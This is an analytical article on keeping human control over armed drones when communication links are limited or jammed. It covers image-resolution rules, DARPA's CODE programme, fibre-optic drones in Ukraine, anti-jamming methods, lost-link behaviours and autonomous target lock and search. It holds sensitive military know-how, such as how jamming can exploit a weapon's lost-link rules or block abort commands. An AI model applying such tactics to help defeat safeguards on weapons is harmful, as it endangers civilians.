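How detailed a still has to be depends on the question the viewer has to answer. The usual starting point is a set of rules that John Johnson, an engineer at a US Army night-vision laboratory, presented in 1958. He had observers look through night-vision equipment at scale models of military vehicles, a howitzer and a soldier. Under the same conditions, they looked at patterns of black and white stripes. He then worked out how many pairs of stripes had to be distinguishable across an object's narrowest side for the observers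 to perform each task half the time.

Viewers needed an image sharp enough to show about one pair of light and dark stripes across an object's narrowest side to detect that something was there. They needed about four pairs to recognise the kind of object, such as a tank or a truck, and about 6.4 to identify the model. A digital picture needs at least two pixels for each pair, so recognition takes about eight pixels across the narrowest side.

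These rules give a rough estimate of how much ground one CODE snapshot can usefully show. At one bit per pixel, which is heavy but workable compression, 100 kilobits hold 100,000 pixels, enough for an image of about 365 by 274.

| Question | Narrowest side | Size of one pixel on the ground | Area in one snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a tank or a truck? | 2.4 m | 30 cm | 110 by 82 m |
| Is it a person? | 50 cm | 6 cm | 23 by 17 m |
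| Is the person holding a rifle or a tool? | 10 cm | 1.25 cm | 4.6 by 3.4 m |

A commander looking for a tank can therefore search an area the size of a football pitch in two seconds. Seeing every rifle in the same area would require 576 snapshots, which take 19 minutes to send, and by then the people in the first snapshot could easily have left.

Johnson's figures are also for success half the time, which is a poor standard for deciding whom to kill. Later work with the same method suggests that observers need about twice as many pixels across the object to succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Doubling the detail in both directions means that each snapshot covers a quarter of the area. The method considers only an object's narrowest side, which makes it less reliable for long, thin objects such as rifles, so the last line of the table is the least certain.

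A tank is military by nature, so recognising one mostly settles what it is. A rifle is much weaker evidence that the person carrying it is a fighter, because farmers and shopkeepers own rifles in many places at war. A fighter may also have left his rifle at home, or may be trying to surrender. Telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on what the person has done over the past hour and who they have been with, which a sharper picture does not show. Some attacks have gone badly wrong even with good video.

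A commander can save a lot of data by looking in stages. One coarse snapshot gives an overview, and the commander can then ask for close-ups of the doorway or the man beside the truck, each of which takes two seconds. This works well if somebody knows where to look and the target allows enough time.

### DARPA's CODE programme

CODE was an attempt to direct attacks in roughly this way. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, invited proposals in April 2014. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) lists three phases, planned to cost about $54 million in total. The software was to let existing aircraft share what they saw, divide up the work and carry on when the enemy jammed their communications. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment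 (CODE)* (2015), an invitation to industry, counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft.

In 2015, most drones needed a pilot, a sensor operator and many analysts. DARPA's CODE program was meant to let one person command six or more aircraft. The agency's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes how the aircraft would recommend actions to a mission supervisor, who would approve them, refuse them or tell the team to collect more data. Of these three responses, only the request for more data puts much load on the communication link.

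The prototype display replaced thousands of steering commands with a few short ones. A commander could circle several aircraft, name them Group 1, circle part of the map and tell Group 1 to search it. The software worked out the routes and gave the group's earlier tasks to other aircraft. According to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the software would either carry out a new plan at once or wait for approval, depending on rules set before the mission. The same software could therefore run with human approval or under looser control, and a commander short of bandwidth could switch between them by changing a setting.

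If ten aircraft share CODE's link equally, each can send one snapshot every 20 seconds. Between snapshots, a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 333 metres, and a person on foot covers about 28, enough to walk out of a house and reach a parked vehicle. The aircraft don't have to share the link equally, so one that has found something can use all of it while the other nine send nothing.

Contractors first flew the software on small RQ-23 Tigershark drones at China Lake in California. Three weeks of tests followed in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft began under a mission commander's supervision. The testers then denied them communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. The aircraft still searched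 for and engaged targets protected by simulated air defences, and some of those targets appeared only during the mission.

The final demonstration took place at Yuma in February 2019, with six Tigersharks and as many as 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) says it succeeded even with communications offline. The test was easier than a war because the targets and threats were virtual, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to carry the software eventually. The testers scaled the threats to match.

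Neither announcement gives the data rate used in the Yuma tests, the number of targets a commander approved, or how often the commander was right. The programme was meant to help one person supervise many aircraft with little data, but it mainly showed what the aircraft could do without supervision. The announcements are good evidence that a team of drones can keep to a plan without a communications link, but hardly any evidence that a person can judge targets over a low-bandwidth link. By Horowitz's definition, an aircraft that finds and engages a new target with its communications cut off is an autonomous weapon.

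Naval Air Systems Command took over the CODE software in 2019. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020) reports that the company used it to fly its Avenger, a jet-powered drone, on 28 October 2020. According to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI*, an operator told the Avenger and five simulated aircraft to search an area for enemy aircraft, and they did so without further direction. The software flew the real aircraft for more than two hours. Searching for aircraft in the open sky avoids most of the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians on the ground, so the flight did little to answer the question raised by CODE's low-bandwidth link.

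### How many robots one person can supervise

At the 2004 workshop that the National Research Council summarised, well before CODE, Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University asked how long an operator can neglect one robot for another before the first robot's performance becomes unacceptable. If a robot can manage alone for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I, one person can look after at most N/I + 1 robots.

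Shoemaker reported at the same workshop that the army's experimental ground vehicles drove themselves about 88 per cent of the time and that each human intervention lasted one to three minutes. If interventions averaged two minutes, a vehicle would drive itself for nearly 15 minutes between them, and one person could look after about eight vehicles. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no two vehicles ever need help at once and that the operator needs no time to work out what has happened to each. It also covers only driving, not decisions about whether to attack.

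The link's data rate and the commander's thinking time separately limit how many targets the commander can judge. Suppose a commander needs five snapshots and one minute of thought for each target. CODE's link could deliver 30 snapshots in that minute, enough for six targets, while the commander judged one. A higher data rate would not help, and further requests for approval would start to queue. Participants at the workshop warned that operators who manage several robots make more mistakes when overloaded, and that a striking but irrelevant picture can draw their attention away from the robot that needs it.

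For some tasks a summary does nearly as well as the full data. In an experiment that Steven Nunnally and colleagues published in 2012, volunteers directed a simulated swarm of robots in a foraging task over links of three different capacities. They did badly on the lowest-capacity link but well on the other two. On the middle one, the display combined the robots' data into a summary of the whole swarm. Summaries suit movement, because a person sending a swarm north needs to know roughly where it is. They are much less useful for approving attacks, because a commander could learn nothing about any one target from an average of six.

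### When software chooses the pictures

A robot with more pictures than it can send needs a rule for choosing among them. The US Army's programme AI for Small Unit Maneuver was developing software to select what a platoon's soldiers receive from their robots. Maciuba told Breaking Defense that the robots would send bursts of "militarily interesting" findings, which the soldiers would see as small pictures pinned to a map.

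Letting software choose which pictures to send over a limited link is difficult to reconcile with the standard that van Diggelen and colleagues propose, in which people make every moral decision and no autonomous behaviour by a machine influences the outcome. They describe a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters fire from the roof of a small apartment building and nobody knows whether there are families inside. Software that looks for military objects would send pictures of the roof, but it might leave out the washing on a balcony and the faces at a window on the floor below. The person deciding on an air strike most needs to see those signs of civilians, and could be misled without them even if every picture sent were accurate.

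Maciuba answered that there was no alternative to giving soldiers a synthetic view, "because we cannot afford the bandwidth to build a real-world view". CODE's designers had a partial answer, since their supervisor could order the team to collect more data. Taken literally, the standard of van Diggelen and colleagues would also rule out much ordinary equipment. Image compression discards detail automatically, and a camera that automatically follows a moving vehicle leaves out the rest of the street.

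Maciuba explains why software has to choose but doesn't show that the choice is good enough for an attack. Designers could reduce the risk by programming the software to look for signs of civilians as well as weapons, and by reserving part of the link for pictures the person requests. At 50 kilobits per second, close-ups of ten windows would take 20 seconds. A commander who must approve the strike can usually wait that long, but under a ten-second veto the bombs would be released before all the close-ups arrived.

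## Ways to keep a usable link and what they cost

CODE's limit of 50 kilobits per second applied to radio. A drone that trails a glass fibre can send its pilot high-definition video through the heaviest jamming, because the signal stays inside the glass. But fibre is not cheap and its range is limited, so a force in a contested environment sometimes still has to loosen control to hit its targets. Every way of protecting a radio link also has drawbacks, but several let a force keep its grade of control by giving up something else.

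### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds cable from an onboard reel as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag the cable behind it. A small laser turns the camera's signal into light, and a receiver beside the pilot turns the light back into a picture. The pilot's commands travel the other way along the same fibre.

A fibre can carry a gigabit per second over 30 kilometres, enough for about 300 streams of high-definition video, and light takes about 0.15 milliseconds to travel that far through glass. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber Optic Drone War* adds that the cable helps where terrain would interfere with radio. Many fibre-optic drones in service use little of this capacity. Урядовий кур'єр's *Ефективні бойові інструменти, які працюють на результат*, an April 2026 article in a Ukrainian government newspaper, reports that most ground stations for these drones were still analogue and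 that operators had to carry three to five incompatible models to their positions.

The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. In 2025 an engineer testing a Ukrainian model said in The Dispatch's *Ukraine Scrambles to Catch Up on the Drone Front* that its cable could reach 10 to 20 kilometres. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* puts the usual maximum at over 30 kilometres, and one Ukrainian unit's model at about 40. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* that Russia began using drones with a range of up to 50 kilometres in late 2025. A Chinese company now sells reels of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres in Russia, according to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026). These sales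 don't prove that any drone has flown 100 kilometres carrying such a reel and a useful warhead.

Weight is the main obstacle. Ordinary coated fibre, a quarter of a millimetre thick, weighs roughly 67 grams per kilometre, so 30 kilometres weighs about 2 kilograms and 100 kilometres about 6.7 kilograms, without the reel. A full canister weighs up to 5 kilograms (The Moscow Times, 2025), which the drone carries in place of explosive. The canister also makes it clumsier and easier to see, and a soldier can shoot the drone down with a good shotgun.

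Sharp manoeuvres, obstacles and passing vehicles can also kink or snap the cable, says Ilya Filimonov, head of research at the Ukrainian manufacturer 3DTech, in РБК-Україна's *П'ять БПЛА на оптоволокні з одного пульту*. His company sells a station that lets one pilot control up to five drones and shows a separate video from each. The drones' cables can tangle at launch, and the pilot can watch only one video closely at a time, even when all five are clear.

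Controlling a drone through fibre-optic cable hides its crew from radio direction-finders. RazomUA's *Up to 2,000 Drones in Donetsk Region* reports that radio reconnaissance in one Ukrainian corps's sector detected 1,800 to 2,000 drones at the same time, none of them on fibre. But the cable leads back to the people who launched the drone. Euromaidan Press describes a Ukrainian team that followed a cable across snow to a Russian drone crew. Following a cable is much harder in fields where hundreds of old ones lie across one another.

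### How widely armies use fibre

Russia first used fibre-optic drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. The Atlantic Council credits the drones with helping to make the Ukrainian position untenable, and notes that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did. The Ukrainian troops depended on a single supply road, which would have made them vulnerable to most weapons.

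Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one service, and "uses" could refer to flights, drones issued or attack drones alone, each of which would give a different share.

Deliveries suggest that fibre-optic drones make up a lower share of FPV drones for Ukraine as a whole. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that state contracts supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and, by April 2026, more than 92 per cent as many again. At that pace the state would deliver about a million in a year, a third of the three million FPV drones that UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine* says Ukraine plans to make. Units also get drones from volunteers and other sources, so the real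 share may be higher. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes an officer of the Guard's Khartiia unit as saying that the state met at most about a third of demand.

Russia also still uses radio drones. In May 2026, an officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade estimated in 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні* that Russian forces on his part of the front used them more often than fibre drones because they fly faster and further. He acknowledged that fibre drones are harder to count, since soldiers mostly discover them after destroying them or by finding the cable.

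### When fibre is worth the money

Fibre became far more expensive in early 2026, as both armies and the builders of AI data centres bought more of it. A manufacturer quoted in EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* saw the price rise from about $4 to $29 per kilometre in less than three months. Another had already paid $5 per kilometre for a batch when the Chinese factory demanded $20 more. According to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times.: Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*, the cable for one 30-kilometre drone can now cost nearly $1,000, while a Starlink terminal costs about $300. Some Ukrainian manufacturers are therefore returning to wireless control, which makes them dependent on SpaceX's speed limits.

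Whether the cable pays for itself depends on what share of radio drones reach their targets. Captain Fedorenko, commander of Ukraine's Achilles regiment, says in Ukrinform's *Ukraine to have more fiber-optic drones by summer-end* that about 30 per cent of ordinary FPV drones do, rising to 60 to 70 per cent where jamming is moderate. The table gives the success rate a fibre drone needs to cost no more per hit than a radio drone, assuming that a radio drone costs $500 and a fibre drone costs the same plus 30 kilometres of cable.

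| Success rate of radio drones | Fibre at $4 per km | Fibre at $30 per km |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 30% | 37% | 84% |
| 60% | 74% | 168% (impossible) |

The 5 per cent row, the best case for fibre, corresponds to the claim in 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that this Ukrainian corps stops up to 95 per cent of enemy drones by jamming. The corps has good reason to overstate that figure. At the old price, fibre made sense almost anywhere with serious jamming, but now it saves money only where jamming is very heavy or the cable is short. The calculation leaves out the smaller warhead, which counts against fibre, and the value of keeping a pilot in control until impact.

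That last benefit matters because the pilot can see who is standing beside the car and turn away in the final second, though the clear picture can also help a pilot who means to hit civilians. Defenders have to shoot the drone down or cut its cable. Fedorov describes one gun turret that tracks such drones by itself and fires once an operator presses a button, so a human can approve the defensive fire too.

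### Radios that are harder to jam

Robotic fast jets and ocean-crossing vessels cannot use a cable, so they need radio. Engineers can make radio more resistant in several ways.

One way to keep a usable link is to spread the signal. The radio replaces each bit with a long pattern of short pulses, and the receiver compares what arrives with the pattern it expects. The pulses of the wanted signal add up, while most of the jamming cancels out. A pattern of 100 pulses makes the signal about 100 times stronger relative to the jamming, but the radio then sends only a hundredth as many bits in the same channel. A link that would have carried 1 megabit per second carries 10 kilobits per second, enough for one of CODE's snapshots every ten seconds. The spread signal can also be weaker than the background noise, so an enemy who doesn't know the pattern may miss it.

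Frequency hopping slows the link less. Both radios jump between channels in a secret order, so a jammer that can't follow has to divide its power among all of them. In the earlier example, a drone 1.7 kilometres from a jammer could receive at most 45 kilobits per second. If the jammer had to cover 100 channels, the signal-to-noise ratio would rise from 0.032 to 3.2 and the limit to about 2.1 megabits per second. But the link would need 100 times as much spectrum. Other hopping radios can share that spectrum if they seldom use the same channel at the same time, which is hard to arrange with 2,000 drones in the air.

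A directional antenna concentrates power towards the other end of the link. One that strengthens a signal 100 times has a beam about 20 degrees wide, so a person or a machine must keep it pointed at the robot as it moves. Listeners outside the beam pick up much less, which helps to hide the crew. On the drone, an antenna that faces back towards the pilot receives less of the jamming from ahead. The pilot's antenna does not have this advantage if the jammer is next to the target, because the jammer and the drone are then in the same beam. Antennas with several elements can combine their signals to cancel jamming from particular directions, but they are heavier and more expensive, and they also work less well when the jammer and the drone are in line.

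Relays get a signal over hills and past the horizon. They also shorten each hop, but two hops on the same channel can't transmit at the same time. On a weak link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, a relay halfway along raises the ratio to 0.4 on each hop and the link's maximum data rate from 138 to about 243 kilobits per second. On a strong link with a ratio of 100, the same relay lowers the maximum from 6.7 to 4.3 megabits per second. The relay is also another aircraft that can be lost, and the enemy can detect its transmissions.

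In a mesh network every robot can act as a relay, so the network can reroute messages when a robot is shot down, but large meshes are slow. Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar showed in 2000 that when n radios scattered at random send messages to one another, each one's share of the data rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n). With 100 radios, each gets less than a quarter of the data rate it would get with 10. Each gets even less if they all send pictures to one commander, because all the data has to pass through that commander's receiver.

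### Sending less

A force can also send less data over the link. One snapshot every ten seconds needs an eighteenth of the data rate of low-resolution video at a low frame rate. Under the Shannon–Hartley limit, the snapshots would get through about 19 times as much jamming as the video on a 1 megahertz channel. The US Army's plan for robots to send selected pictures in bursts is based on this idea.

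A robot that can find its own way across a field needs less communication, because nobody has to watch every metre of the drive. Maciuba told Breaking Defense, "The more autonomy you have, the less communications you need," and this is true of driving. But a person who has to approve an attack needs the same evidence whether or not the robot drove itself there.

An abort command needs so little data that a force can reserve a separate channel for it. A 100-bit message could use 20 bits to identify the weapon, 16 to number the message so that an enemy can't replay an old one, and 64 to prove who sent it. The 250-bit message assumed earlier would have room for extras, such as a place to divert to.

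Suppose a link starts at 6.7 megabits per second and worsening conditions halve its data rate every ten seconds.

| What has to get through | Data rate needed | Time until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| High-definition video | 3.3 Mbit/s | 10 seconds |
| Small, slow video | 180 kbit/s | 52 seconds |
| One snapshot every two seconds | 50 kbit/s | 71 seconds |
| One 100-bit abort message a second | 100 bit/s | 160 seconds |

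The abort message can still get through for 108 seconds after the small video is lost. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in that time. The operator can no longer see through its camera, so they have to learn of any reason to abort from another source, perhaps a second drone or a soldier who can see the street.

The drone also loses the channel before it reaches the target. If the pilot and the equally powerful jammer are 11 kilometres apart, the message could in theory reach the drone until the drone was about 90 metres from the jammer. A real radio that needed 100 times as much signal would lose the message at about 850 metres, 30 seconds before the drone reached the jammer. If the jammer stands beside the target, nobody can call off the attack in its last half-minute.

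Even so, a reserved channel seems an improvement that would use few resources on drones that finish an attack under terminal guidance. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly Ukrainian drones by hand until software takes over for the last part of the flight. The channel would use 0.2 per cent of CODE's 50 kilobits per second and add a little weight if it had its own receiver.

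### Moving the controller closer

A robot receives 100 times as much signal power from an aircraft 30 kilometres away as from an equally powerful transmitter 300 kilometres away. If the distant transmitter could send 138 kilobits per second, the aircraft could send 3.5 megabits per second on the same channel, just enough in theory for high-definition video.

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft programme is developing jet-powered drones that would fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from their pilots. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The Air Force planned to decide on production during the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. In a separate test in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an Avenger, the drone that had earlier flown with CODE's software.

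The Air Force says that people will authorise lethal attacks. A fighter pilot directing drones has little attention to spare for that decision, because he is also flying an aircraft and trying not to be shot down. At 900 kilometres an hour, his jet covers 15 kilometres in the minute it might take to judge one target. He can more easily tell a drone to attack an enemy aircraft on radar than study a courtyard for signs of children.

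Controlling a drone from nearby also puts the crew in danger. Russia advertises surface-to-air missiles with a range of about 400 kilometres, so a fighter 30 kilometres from a drone over a defended target is well within range, and the fighter's transmissions can help to reveal its position. On the ground, the Uran-9's operators were also endangered by having to stay close to their robot.

In Ukraine, 3DTech is preparing a combat test in which pilots control its fibre-optic station remotely through Starlink. The crew could stay far from the launch site while the cable carried the signal through the jamming near the front, but they would again need SpaceX's permission to fly.

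### Comparing the methods

Military robots can sometimes remain both effective and under close human control in a contested environment. Fibre-optic cable allows the tightest control at ranges up to a few tens of kilometres. Its drawbacks are expense and a smaller explosive payload rather than limited bandwidth. At longer ranges, or for anything fast, live video is harder to protect, and having a human approve actions from still pictures is more realistic. The choice between control and effectiveness is hardest for cheap, long-range drones looking for moving targets, because they can't trail a cable that far and aren't worth risking a crew for.

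| Method | Data rate | Range | Main cost | Human control it can preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Ample for high-definition video | Usually 15 to 40 km, reportedly up to 50 | About $30 per km, payload, speed | Teleoperation until impact |
| Spread signal | Falls as resistance to jamming rises | That of ordinary radio, or more at low data rates | Data rate | Approval from stills, abort |
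| Frequency hopping | Megabits if the jammer can't follow | That of ordinary radio | A wide band of frequencies | Teleoperation under moderate jamming |
| Directional antenna | Higher | Longer | Pointing, size, weight | Teleoperation if the jammer is outside the beam |
| Relays and mesh | Higher on weak links, lower on strong ones | Past hills and the horizon | Extra aircraft, delay, more transmitters to find | Teleoperation over a few hops, approval over many |
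| Selected pictures | About 10 kbit/s | Longer than video | Evidence that the software leaves out | Approval |
| Reserved abort channel | 100 bit/s | Longest for a given radio | No picture | Abort only |
| Crewed aircraft nearby | Up to megabits | That of the crewed aircraft | Danger to the crew, the pilot's attention | Approval, or a veto if time allows |

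## What a weapon does when the link fails

Even a well-protected link can fail. When it does, the robot follows the lost-link behaviour that its designers or crew programmed before launch. It may return or land, wait and try to reconnect, break off an attack, continue to a target that a person has chosen, or search for new targets within set limits. With the behaviours later in this list, the force generally loses fewer missions but leaves more of the attack to software.

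The software usually detects a lost link with a timer that starts when commands stop arriving. With a one-minute timer, a Uran-9 in Syria would have reacted only to the two long losses of control that Anisimov described, and not to the 17 shorter ones. But a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would cover 2 kilometres in that minute with nobody in control. A one-second timer would reduce this to 33 metres, though briefly passing behind some trees could then end the mission.

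A timer on the robot that checks for incoming commands can't detect when only the video is lost, because the commands keep arriving. Designers can deal with this by making the pilot confirm every few seconds that the picture is still usable.

### Returning, landing and waiting

Many larger drones turn back once the link has been down for a set time. The mission is lost, but the force may recover the aircraft, and nobody at the target is harmed. The flight home still carries some risk, because the drone may carry its weapons over towns and nobody can steer it away from other aircraft.

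A drone can return only if it can work out its own position, which Jajcay's drones could not do because they had no compass or satellite receiver. A cheap FPV drone that loses its commands commonly stops its motors and falls. This spares the people near the target but can leave an unexploded warhead in a field where a farmer might find it.

The return program can also fail. In August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter on a test flight from Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back, and it flew about 37 kilometres, into the restricted airspace around Washington, before the Navy regained control.

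Landing on the spot suits a small drone with little battery left, and a ground robot can stop where it is. But behind enemy lines, this lets the enemy capture the machine, and the enemy may be able to force it to land or stop. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's control link to force it onto autopilot, then sent it false satellite-navigation signals until it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was right. The method he described depends on knowing what the drone does when it loses its link, since a drone that kept circling would not have tried to land.

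A drone with plenty of fuel can keep flying while its crew tries to reconnect. The American MQ-9 Reaper typically follows a preset route after losing contact. In September 2009, a Reaper stopped responding over Afghanistan and headed for Tajikistan. An American fighter shot out its engine before it reached the border, and the drone's crew then regained contact and steered it into a mountain.

Waiting uses fuel and time, and a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after ten minutes. A defender who knows that the drone will wait can keep jamming until the drone runs low on fuel or comes within range of air defences. Civilians face little danger as long as the drone needs a new approval once the link returns. If it acts on the old approval, it may attack a car that was empty when the operator approved the attack but now has a family in it. An expiry time in the approval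 message prevents the drone from acting on an old approval.

### Breaking off the attack

A one-way drone that loses its link during an attack usually can't return, but it can destroy itself or crash on empty ground. UNIAN, relaying an August 2026 article from Business Insider, reports that Blaze, a drone the Latvian company Origin Robotics makes to intercept other drones, destroys itself if its link breaks. It also reports that Blaze tracks its target by itself and that a person confirms each attack.

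Under this rule, no attack continues after the person who approved it loses the ability to stop it. That isn't always safer for civilians. If Blaze breaks off its interception of an attack drone heading for a block of flats, the attack drone flies on. Completing the interception would probably endanger fewer people, even with debris falling on the streets below, because it happens in the air, away from bystanders.

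The rule gives defenders a cheap way to protect targets on the ground. In the earlier example of a pilot and a jammer 11 kilometres apart, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and needs at least 45 kilobits per second loses its link a minute before it reaches the jammer. If the jammer is beside the target, every drone with this rule will break off at that point. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help for long, because crews can work it out by watching dozens of drones turn away or blow up at the same distance, or by examining captured ones.

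### Target lock in Ukraine

Ukraine counters such jamming with drones that complete an attack even if they lose the operator's commands or the video link. The operator marks a target on the video, and software on the drone then tracks it from one picture to the next and steers towards it.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyzes lessons from the fighting for Ukraine's 413th Regiment, told Business Insider that this "target lock" is very useful. According to UNIAN, he said operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because of the way many of the drones are built.

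His example of the second cause was the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy. It communicates through an onboard Starlink terminal, and a steep dive or a sharp manoeuvre can turn the antenna away from the satellites. The attack itself can break the link, even without enemy jamming. If the link breaks 1,000 metres from the target in a dive at 180 kilometres an hour, the drone flies the last 20 seconds without a pilot. A fibre-optic drone avoids this problem.

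How long the drone flies on its own varies. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, another account of the Zhluktenko interview, describes the lock as covering the last seconds of flight. Mex, the pilot whom Pavlov and Hunder interviewed, described setting a point 2 or 3 kilometres from a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, that would mean one to two minutes of flying on its own.

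Software can also take over while the link still works. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says the operator of a LITAVR, a drone made by F-Drones, controls only its speed in the final phase. This description leaves unclear whether the operator can still cancel the attack. Zhluktenko said that all systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a large extent", which allows for exceptions.

Once a drone has locked onto a target, jamming no longer saves the target, but it does block an abort command. A defender with a decoy could wait until the drone locks onto it and then start jamming, so that a pilot who notices the trick can't call the drone back. A defender willing to endanger civilians could also start jamming as people approach a real target, though there seems to be no documented case of this.

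### How a lock goes wrong

A simple tracker stores the image patch that the operator marked and looks for the closest match in the next picture. It keeps updating the stored patch because the target grows and changes shape as the drone approaches. A small error can bring background into the patch, and after many updates the lock may have slipped from a truck to the wall behind it. The lock can also shift to a similar vehicle that passes in front of the target.

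Designers have to decide how close a match the software will accept. If they accept poor matches, the drone can keep going through smoke but may follow the wrong car. If they require close matches, it will lose more targets and need another rule for what to do when it has neither a lock nor a link. Software that recognises types of object, as Mex's apparently did, may lose a car behind a building and then lock onto a different one, in effect selecting a new target.

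A decoy can deceive the person choosing the target before the software locks on. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that Russian drones had spotted wooden copies of American rocket launchers and passed on their positions, and that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A pilot with live video may notice in the last few hundred metres that a launcher is wooden. A drone that has locked onto the copy and has no link will hit it unless its software can recognise the difference. If the decoy is beside a house, the strike endangers the people inside.

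Even if the lock works perfectly, the weapon can kill a civilian who arrives after a person last checked the scene. The table uses invented numbers to show how both dangers grow with time. It assumes that a lock has a 0.5 per cent chance of slipping each second, and that people come near the target at random, on average once every ten minutes on a quiet road and once a minute on a busy street.

| Time since the last human look | Distance flown at 100 km/h | Chance that the lock has slipped | Chance that someone has come near, quiet road | Chance that someone has come near, busy street |
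|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 140 m | 2.5% | 1% | 8% |
| 20 seconds | 560 m | 10% | 3% | 28% |
| 90 seconds | 2.5 km | 36% | 14% | 78% |

Most of the risk on a quiet road is that the tracker will slip off its target, which may only cause a miss. Passers-by are the main risk on a busy street, where a better tracker wouldn't help unless it could also recognise people and break off the attack. A commander could avoid long locks on busy streets, the worst combination, by allowing locks of a few seconds anywhere but longer ones only over open country.

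Published hit rates for target lock are scarce. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and its 10–20 per cent starting rate is well below the rate Jajcay's team achieved. There seems to be no public count of how often a lock ends on the wrong object.

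Jajcay's figures suggest a smaller gain. Of every 100 sorties, his team lost 31 to jamming and hit the target with 43. Suppose the pilot had already marked a target in half of the jammed flights and the software then hit 70 per cent of those targets. The team would gain about 11 hits, for a total of 54. About 15 drones would have finished their flights with nobody able to stop them. If pilots normally call off one attack in 20 at the last moment, they would have called off fewer than one of those 15. Nobody seems to publish how often pilots call off attacks, and the rate is probably much higher in a town than over a trench line.

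### Searching for new targets

If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone has nothing to lock on to. To avoid losing the mission, a force can let the drone search by itself, usually for one type of target, in a set area and for a limited time. This preserves the most missions, but no person looks at the particular object before the drone attacks it.

The danger to civilians depends heavily on the type of target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. Few civilian objects give off signals like those of an air-defence radar. Britain's original Brimstone missile could search a set area for armoured vehicles and destroy itself if it found none. A search for cars or armed men would put far more civilians at risk.

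If a weapon is allowed to attack without human approval when its link fails, an enemy can choose when to switch it to its loosest form of control by jamming the link. The enemy could prepare by filling the search area with decoys or hiding among civilian vehicles. But the enemy gains less from jamming a weapon that will attack anyway, so the rule may discourage some jamming.

Even a narrow search can go beyond what a commander approved. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were found, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may also contain other tanks. It is unclear whether the swarm may look for the original tanks one by one. If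 the link has failed, the swarm cannot refer that question to the commander, so someone must have settled it before launch.

Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is hard to classify as either finishing a chosen attack or searching for a target. Trucks secretly carried small drones close to the bases. According to Ukraine's account, reported by UNIAN, the attack hit 41 aircraft, and some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route and carried warheads that activated automatically when they detected a target. Just Security reports that operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and that the drones' software could then correct their course, rank targets and set off the warhead.

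A drone that lost its signal after a pilot had picked a row of bombers was carrying out a human decision. If the signal failed earlier and the warhead activated at the first bomber the software recognised, the software selected the target. Neither account includes how many drones lost their signal or what those drones hit. The total number of aircraft hit is also disputed, since American officials told Reuters that the attack had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. The risk to civilians was low whether a pilot or the software selected the target, because the targets were military aircraft parked in the open on military bases.

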